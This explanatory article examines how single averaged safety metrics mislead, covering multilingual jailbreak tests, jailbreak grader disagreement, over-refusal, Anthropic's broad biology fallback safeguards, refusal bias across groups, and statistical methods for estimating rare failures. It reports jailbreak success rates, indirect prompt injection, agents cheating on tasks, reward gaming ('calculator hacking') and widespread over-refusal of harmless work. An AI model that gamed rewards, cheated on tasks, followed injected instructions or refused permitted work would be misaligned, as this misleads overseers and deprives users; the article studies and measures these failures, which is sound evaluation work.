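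Most safety tests use English. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares many words with English. They used 400 openly harmful requests, 100 in each of four categories, and had them translated into both Nigerian languages. Native speakers graded 120 sampled responses for each model and language, judging separately whether each response was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

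| Model | Attack success rate, English | Attack success rate, Yoruba | Attack success rate, Pidgin | Yoruba requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |
| *Mean* | *26%* | *19%* | *31%* | *40%* |

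Poor understanding of Yoruba, shown in the last column, may explain why it has the safest mean of the three languages. Qwen3 32B gave harmful responses to only 1% of the Yoruba requests, but it understood only 8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request. Neither result is evidence of safety, because a later version that understood Yoruba better might also give more harmful help.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's low rate is more convincing, because it understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and refused 55%. GPT-4o Mini understood most of them too, but its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its attack success rate more than doubled. Averaging across the models combines refusals, harmful answers and failures to understand the request.

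Averaging the three languages also hides the differences between them. The mean is 25%, almost the same as for English alone, because the low Yoruba figure offsets the high Pidgin one. A developer who added Yoruba and Pidgin to an English test could therefore see almost no change in the overall score and conclude that language made no difference.

The higher attack success rate in Pidgin comes mostly from requests for cultural stereotypes, where the rate was 26% in English and 44% in Pidgin. In the other three categories, it was 22% to 29% in English and 27% in Pidgin. A breakdown by language alone would hide this and make the models look somewhat less safe in Pidgin generally.

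The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o Mini scored only 50% in English, although it almost certainly understood more than half of the requests. Its short refusals may have given the graders too little to judge. For Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, the attack success rate (11%) is higher than the comprehension rate (8%), so some responses must have counted as harmful without showing understanding. Dividing the attack success rate by the comprehension rate to correct for poor comprehension would therefore give a figure above 100%. It is safer to report both rates, as Anyanwu and colleagues recommend, and to treat safety as unknown where comprehension is poor. The study's percentages may not apply to current models, since the ones it tested are now old, but any test in a language that a model handles badly can have the same problem.

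Long conversations may also increase risk more in some languages than in others. Anyanwu and colleagues cite earlier work by Singhania and colleagues, who found models about 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than at the first. When the conversations were in other languages, the increase was up to 195%. A developer who tests long conversations only in English, and other languages only with single messages, could miss this combined effect.

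### One set of attacks, three averages

The grader also affects the average. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied eight published jailbreak methods to three small models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and calculated the mean attack success rate with three grading procedures.

| Grading procedure | What counts as a success | Mean, eight jailbreak methods | Mean with unmodified requests added |
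|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | No phrase from a list of refusals | 68.3% | 62.1% |
| Trained classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| Language model with written criteria | No refusal, and a specific and convincing answer | 26.8% | 24.7% |

The last column adds the results for the same requests without a jailbreak. These requests rarely succeeded, so including them lowers every average, even though the models and methods are the same.

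The grading procedure makes a much bigger difference. One method, which involved translation, had a success rate of 96.0% when graded by keyword matching but 2.7% when graded by the language model, which moved it from first to last among the eight methods. The researchers read 50 of its final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a response gives no harmful help, but the keyword list counts it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. Keyword matching therefore makes a confused model look dangerous, which is the opposite of the error in the Yoruba results, where confused models looked safe.

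No procedure was the strictest for every method. For another method, the trained classifier found no successes, while the language model found a 37.3% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the graders against independent human labels, so the gap between 20.0% and 68.3% shows that the procedures disagree but not which one is right.

Even with the language model as the only grader, the 26.8% average hides large differences between models, with means of 10% for Llama 2, 23% for Qwen3 and 47% for Vicuna. One of the eight methods succeeded on all 50 requests for Vicuna. An average over methods is the success rate to expect from an attacker who picks a method at random, but a real attacker can keep using the one that works best.

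The number of attempts also affects the score, because the study counts a request as a success if any of its allowed responses succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on Vicuna, and one led 64% to 32%. When they changed how many responses each method could produce and simplified the leading method's search, that method trailed 16% to 66%. In another experiment, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one attempt each, none succeeded. After 100 attempts each, the language model classified half of the requests as having produced at least one harmful answer, and one researcher's informal reading put the share at about 42%.

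OpenAI's figures for its October 2025 update vary in a similar way. OpenAI measured the fall in undesirable responses in real traffic, on its difficult test sets and by asking clinicians to judge responses.

| Subject | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall on the difficult tests | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | about 90% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | about 60% | 52% |
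| Emotional reliance | about 80% | about 95% | 42% |

The figures for the difficult tests are calculated from the published pass rates. For example, the pass rate on suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%, so the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the August version of GPT-5, so some of the spread comes from the different baselines. The clinicians' judgements are also uncertain, since they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses. All three columns indicate an improvement, but readers would get very different impressions of the update from "undesirable responses fell by 39%" and "undesirable responses fell by 90%".

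### Overall claims in recent safety reports

More recent system cards cover more situations. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists separate sections on users under 18, jailbreaks over several turns, and mental health tests with simulated users. The section on monitorability, or how well people or software can detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning, has separate headings for aggregate findings and findings for each test environment.

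OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a much broader summary of the same model. It describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without giving scores by category. It also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Because this is a total, one kind of failure could still have become more common while others became rarer. However, the overview does report that Astra's monitorability is worse than Sol's, although OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall. A single safety score could have hidden that decline.

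Readers can't easily compare a category's scores from one card to the next. In the results for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because its policies, graders and test sets change. A rising score might therefore reflect a better model, easier prompts or a more lenient grader. Running old and new models on the same test avoids the problem, and OpenAI's cards include such comparisons.

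Independent testers use averages too. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

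Multiplying a score by 25, the number of scenarios, shows how unevenly the cheating could be distributed. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% could mean that it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or that it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. A company that wanted an agent for work like that in the two scenarios would need to know which was true. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating happened in one scenario, its rate there would still be only about 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score is so high that it must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

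According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes data for each of the cheating test's 11 environments, so users can look for such concentrations. The unit is easy to confuse, though. Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios, but Gray Swan counts runs. He also reports that the ranking changes with the kind of risk. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for avoiding cheating, but Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

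Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. In one set of results, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once, and they averaged about 133 successes each.

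## What does a single refusal rate hide?

A model could get a perfect score on every test for harmful answers by declining every request. Developers therefore measure refusals too, and often present a low refusal rate as evidence that a safe model is still useful. But a single refusal rate counts correct and mistaken refusals together.

### Two errors in one number

A model can fail by answering a harmful request or by declining a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal. Suppose testers send the same 1,000 requests to two models.

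| | Declines, of 200 harmful requests | Declines, of 800 harmless requests | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 192 | 8 | 20% |
| Model B | 24 | 176 | 20% |

Model A declines 96% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Model B answers most of the harmful requests but turns away 22% of the harmless ones. In general,

refusal rate = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × r

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, m is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and r is the over-refusal rate. Even if h is known, many combinations of m and r give the same result.

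In ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the refusal rate mostly measures over-refusal. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing all the harmful requests instead of none raises the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured the two errors separately in 21 freely downloadable models. These are some of their results on a test called OR-Bench.

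| Model | Harmless requests declined | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The model Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032), although with so few models a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. Developers can still face a trade-off, because making a model's filter stricter will usually reduce unsafe answers but increase refusals of harmless requests. Models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The over-refusal rates are more reliable than the unsafe-answer rates, because the language models used to grade the responses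 often gave conflicting ratings of which answers were unsafe.

*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 leading models on biology research prompts, measures this ability with Youden's J. In the simplest case, J is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Model A in the first table scores 0.95 and Model B scores −0.10. But J is still a single number. A model that refuses every harmful request and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.9, and so does a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, even though the difference matters a great deal when the requests are about dangerous pathogens.

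### Under 5% of sessions, and almost all of biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but with extra safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other subjects. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. This fallback may not count as a refusal, because the user still gets an answer.

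Anthropic said in its launch post for Fable 5 that the safeguards triggered "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". Two months later, it said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked".

A model can trigger a fallback in under 5% of all sessions and in nearly every session involving biology, because most people use it for other things. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 sessions involve biology, and that 29 of those trigger a fallback, along with 15 of the other 970. The rate for biology is 97%, but the other sessions dilute it to an overall rate of 4.4%. The two rates also limit how common biology sessions can be. If nearly all of them triggered a fallback and the overall rate was under 5%, they made up no more than about one session in 20.

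The launch post disclosed the block further down, where it said that Fable would fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. But a biologist who saw only the 5% figure would have had no reason to expect the block.

The average also hides differences between users. A rate of 5% could mean that every user gets a fallback in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 gets one in every session. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites a complaint from Mike Famulare, who studies disease at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare reported a fallback on the first turn of essentially every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which the only user input was "hello!".

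The cause in that case is unclear. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so material the user never typed can trigger them. If that happened here, a person's job may affect the fallback rate even when the question is harmless. The same help page says that after a fallback in the apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. One flagged message can therefore affect many later answers, which a count of flagged messages would miss.

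### A very low over-refusal score

Anthropic also tested Fable 5 on requests about sensitive subjects that the model should answer. Its *System Card* (2026) gives rates for both errors, refusing requests the model should answer and answering requests it should refuse, across 16 policy areas and seven languages.

| Claude Fable 5 | Direct access for developers | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a harmful response | 3.06% | 1.49% |
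| Harmless requests declined | 0.01% | 0.49% |

On the Claude.ai website, which adds standing instructions to the model, Fable 5 gave about half as many harmful responses but declined more harmless requests. A single refusal rate could not have shown that the two errors moved in opposite directions.

Fable 5 had an over-refusal rate of 0.01% even though almost all biology was blocked. One likely explanation is that the test contained few ordinary biology questions, since Anthropic built it around the subjects of its usage policy. Another is that answers from Opus 4.8 weren't counted as refusals. The figure could be correct in either case, but it would be of little use to someone who wanted Fable 5 to explain a blood test.

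Refusals can also come from different parts of a system. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that when harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous were sent to Claude Opus 5, a classifier blocked 17.4% of them and the model itself refused 6.2%. Retraining the model would not reduce the number of prompts the classifier blocks.

### What independent testers found

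Outside testers soon triggered the safeguards. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from several testers. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, which gives AI agents long tasks, the safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks.

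| What the figure covers | Unit | Share with a refusal or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's users | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity | Questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because they are based on different units and, above all, different mixtures of subjects. None of the three tests resembles ordinary use, so 35% is no better than 5% as an estimate of the rate a typical user would encounter.

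Testers also had to decide how to score a blocked request. Counting it as a failure measures what a developer gets without a fallback. Accepting the fallback answer from Opus 4.8 measures what most users get. Leaving the request out gives a better idea of what Fable 5 itself can do. Vals AI used the first two methods. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, among the benchmarks that the safeguards affected most.

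| Claude Fable 5 | Accepting fallback answers | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index fell by less than a quarter of a point, while the GPQA Diamond score fell by almost 38 points and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. The safeguards could have triggered often despite the small change in the index, because a fallback affects this comparison only when Opus 4.8 got the answer right. If Opus had failed every flagged task, the two scores would have been identical.

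Agents' Last Exam shows how leaving out blocked tasks can inflate a model's score. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When Opus 4.8 took over part or all of a task, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the combined score was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. A 35% intervention rate would give a combined score of about 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the groups probably don't match exactly. The tasks that trigger safeguards may also be harder than the rest, in which case the change of model doesn't explain all of the drop.

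Software can obscure the difference between a refusal and a failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns users of its testing tool that a refusal typically scores zero, just like a wrong answer. When a fallback model answers, Anthropic's developer interface doesn't report which category of safeguard triggered, so testers can count the fallbacks but have to work out which subjects triggered them.

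### The August update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what to block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would mostly go through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still fall back to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

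Anthropic also estimated how much total fallbacks would fall in each product. Dividing each estimate by 85% gives the approximate share of earlier fallbacks that came from biology, assuming that biology fallbacks fell by the same percentage in every product and other fallbacks stayed the same.

| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Implied earlier share from biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% |
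| Cowork, an agent for office work | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform, for developers | 7% | 8% |

The same update would remove two-thirds of fallbacks for people chatting on the website but hardly any for developers on the Claude Platform, where most fallbacks apparently came from other subjects. An average over all four products would depend largely on which one had the most fallbacks.

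Some coverage has confused these reductions with fallback rates. A 67% fall means that the rate dropped to about a third of what it was. If 6% of Claude.ai sessions had included a fallback before the update, about 2% would afterwards. A product that had few fallbacks to begin with could still have fewer after a 7% fall than another product has after a 67% fall.

A fall in fallbacks is also evidence about only one of the two errors. Switching the classifier off would have eliminated biology fallbacks. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is work that could serve good or bad ends. Comparing the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers missed would be a stronger test of whether the update improved the classifier or only made it less strict.

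Even "biology" was too broad a category. The biology software company LatchBio tested the next model, Fable 5.1, when it was released in September. The model answered only seven tasks in one set of 100. It almost always refused work on pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity, and refused some analysis of human genes with no obvious connection to weapons, but it never refused tasks about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish. An 85% fall in refusals across all biology requests can occur even if the model refuses nearly all drug research, because far more people ask about their symptoms than design drugs.

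LatchBio's refusal rates also depended on the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. A refusal partway through can lose the user part of an analysis, which is worse than a refusal at the start, but both count equally in a refusal rate.

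Cybersecurity also remained a problem for Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting tasks with a fallback as failures lowered the overall index only from 67.87% to 66.85%, but lowered the score on SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback, from 22.90% to 10.69%. In Artificial Analysis's tests of Fable 5.1, fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. June's 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show that fallback use halved. A task with a one-word fallback answer counts as a whole task in June's figure but adds almost nothing to September's 4%.

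### Was the broad block justified?

Anthropic defends the block by arguing that it would be worse for Fable 5 to give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere than to refuse a scientist developing a treatment. The requests can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says that a narrower classifier needed more research, and that waiting for it would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

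A simple calculation shows how such a policy can make sense. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, H is the expected harm from answering it and C is the cost of needlessly blocking a harmless one, then blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is 100,000 times C, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds about one in 100,000. Most blocked requests would then be harmless even if the policy were correct. Fallbacks strengthen the argument by lowering C, since an answer from a slightly weaker model is better for the user than no answer.

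Nobody knows H or p with much confidence, and C includes delays to medical research. If the August classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. Those fallbacks were a real drawback, but they don't settle whether Anthropic should have waited, because the better classifier did not exist in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios on launch day that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back over time.

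The 5% average described the policy poorly, because a well-justified block on biology, a badly designed one and a classifier that flagged one session in 20 at random would all have produced the same figure. Judging the decision requires the fallback rate within biology, the share of those fallbacks that were mistakes and some estimate of the danger avoided.

### Who gets refused

A model can also refuse more often for some groups of people than for others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answer questions about abortion stigma in the role of 627 different people. The model refused for about 9% overall, but for 60% of those aged 15 to 18 and 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. It refused for 42.6% of the very religious and 7.8% of the somewhat religious. In some refusals, the model gave the involvement of a minor as the reason, so caution about minors may explain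 part of the age gap, but it less easily explains the difference by religion. The refusals also remove many of the people whose experience of stigma such a survey is meant to capture.

Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar pattern in requests that mention particular groups. The same Llama model refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. A related model refused to respond to a message whose writer said they were proud to be Jewish. The mix effect can distort comparisons that pool harmful and harmless prompts, because some groups appear more often in the hateful prompts, which models should refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for this, and the correction was as large as 2.16 percentage points for one model.

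Refusal rates also vary between political subjects. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that two Llama models refused mostly on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate and healthcare. A breakdown can also be reassuring. In Anthropic's political test of 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, Fable 5 refused more often than other recent Claude models, mainly when asked for one-sided essays or its own opinion. In most cases it treated both requests in a pair alike, and the remaining refusals were roughly balanced between political directions. Many of the responses counted as refusals were partial answers, such as an outline with counterarguments.

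Some bias tests discard refusals before scoring because a refusal contains no opinion to grade, so they can miss unequal refusals. If a model answers every question about one nationality politely but refuses half of those about another, such a test scores only the polite answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found differences of this kind in some small models but not in others, so it can't show how common they are. Its clearest case involved prompts about North Koreans, where the models may have been reacting to sanctions rather than nationality.

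## How are failures too rare for a test set found and estimated?

Refusals and fallbacks happen often enough for testers to count, but the most dangerous failures may be so rare that testers find none and report a failure rate of zero.

If p is the chance that one response fails, n is the number of responses and failures are independent, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

expected number of failures = n × p

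For a failure with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per response, this gives:

| Responses | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 100 |

If a model fails once in every 100,000 responses on average, a test of 1,000 responses will miss the failure about 99% of the time. At that rate, a service that sends 10 million responses a day would still produce about 100 failures daily. Even if the model failed ten times as often, about nine in ten such tests would find no failures.

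### Rerunning real conversations

One solution is a much larger test that resembles real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at OpenAI. Researchers took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next response, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases.

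Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary traffic, the failure rate in the simulation is also a forecast of the rate after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts cover only forbidden content, for which they predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

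The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

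Failure rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison. An accurate forecast of the average could therefore be wrong for a particular week.

Even this approach can miss new kinds of misbehaviour rarer than its detection threshold, which Williams and colleagues set at about 0.003% of traffic, or 1 response in 33,000. At 10 million responses a day, a failure just below that threshold would happen almost 300 times a day.

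### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that one prompt in 100,000 fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in 100,000 answers. In the first case, testers need only one answer to see the failure, but they have to find the right prompt. In the second, any prompt will do, but testers need a great many answers. Most real failures are probably between these two extremes.

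Answers to the same prompt vary because a language model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated. Many safety tests instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it misses any harmful answer other than the greedy one. If each random answer has a probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 1%, someone who asks 16 times has a 15% chance of getting a harmful answer, even if the greedy answer is safe.

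Testing one random answer per prompt is better because it gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate. But it can't show which prompts are risky, or how likely a user is to get a failure by trying repeatedly.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they compared the model's greedy answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers, using a trained classifier to judge which were harmful.

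| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the greedy test, but repeated sampling separates them clearly.

Some of the answers flagged as harmful may be false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer were safe. False alarms probably don't explain most of the result, because Olmo-3-7B had flagged answers on only 17.9% of requests. But the classifier could make more mistakes with some models' wording than with others', so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

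Attack prompts may need far fewer attempts to produce a harmful answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that for seven models, 15% to 27% of attack prompts had a safe greedy answer but at least one harmful answer among eight random ones. The attack success rate rose from 3% with greedy decoding to 28% with eight attempts for DeepSeek-R1 Distill, and from 60% to 75% for an older model, Phi-2. DeepSeek's model therefore looks 20 times as safe as Phi-2 with greedy decoding, but less than three times as safe with eight attempts. Joshi and colleagues call these results simulations, so the results are weaker evidence than Angell and colleagues' direct counts.

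### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will look safe in most tests, but it is much closer to failing than one that does so once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses of this kind in a four-step method for predicting failures that had not yet happened.

1. For each test prompt, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
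2. Convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the score, and therefore the elicitation probability, of the riskiest prompt among n.

The fitted line has the form

log(1/n) = a × score + b

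where a and b are constants estimated from the ten prompts. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that it has the shape called Gumbel, for which the line is approximately straight.

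Suppose that the top 1% of test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the top one prompt in 100 to the top one in 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold step reduces it by another third.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | |
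|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | from the test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | from the test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of these 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful answers. But the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 similar prompts would get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

The same probabilities can give the chance that anything goes wrong in a whole deployment:

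chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first prompt, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous, because many tiny probabilities add up.

To check their forecasts, they generated up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several Claude models on them. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sizes and models. The method, which fits a curve to only the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time.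 A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is off by a factor of 1,000, but the difference matters only in a very large deployment.

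The experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate from the model's own token probabilities, but a real harmful answer could be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per request and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

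The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. This is reasonable for a stable product, but attackers change their prompts when they learn what works, and users find new uses for a more capable model. The line is fitted to only ten prompts, so a different test set could give a different one. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from a 1,000-prompt test to a billion prompts means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and it is hard to check whether the line stays straight that far.

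### Sampling from an unsafe copy

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting how risk grows with use from estimating the probability of one particular rare event. For a single prompt, the obvious method is to sample thousands of answers and count the harmful ones, but this requires much more computation when harmful answers are very rare. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation with importance sampling, in which they sampled from an altered model that produces harmful answers more often, then weighted the results to correct for the change.

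Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives it once in ten. Each time the altered model gives this answer, it counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or one-thousandth, of a failure. In 500 samples, the answer should appear about 50 times, which adds up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of 1 in 10,000. With the real model, 500 samples would have only about a 5% chance of including the answer even once.

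In general, the estimate is the average over all samples of

h × (probability of the answer under the real model) ÷ (probability of the answer under the altered model)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one.

Angell and colleagues made the altered model by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They recorded these signals for safe and unsafe examples and added the average difference to the model's signals at an adjustable strength. If the steering is too strong, the altered model writes answers that the real one would almost never give, and a few samples with extreme weights can dominate the estimate. To limit this, the researchers could mix the two models' token probabilities, or let the altered model begin an answer and the real one finish it. They used 10% of the requests to choose the best combination of settings.

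The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and it helped most when the failures were rarest.

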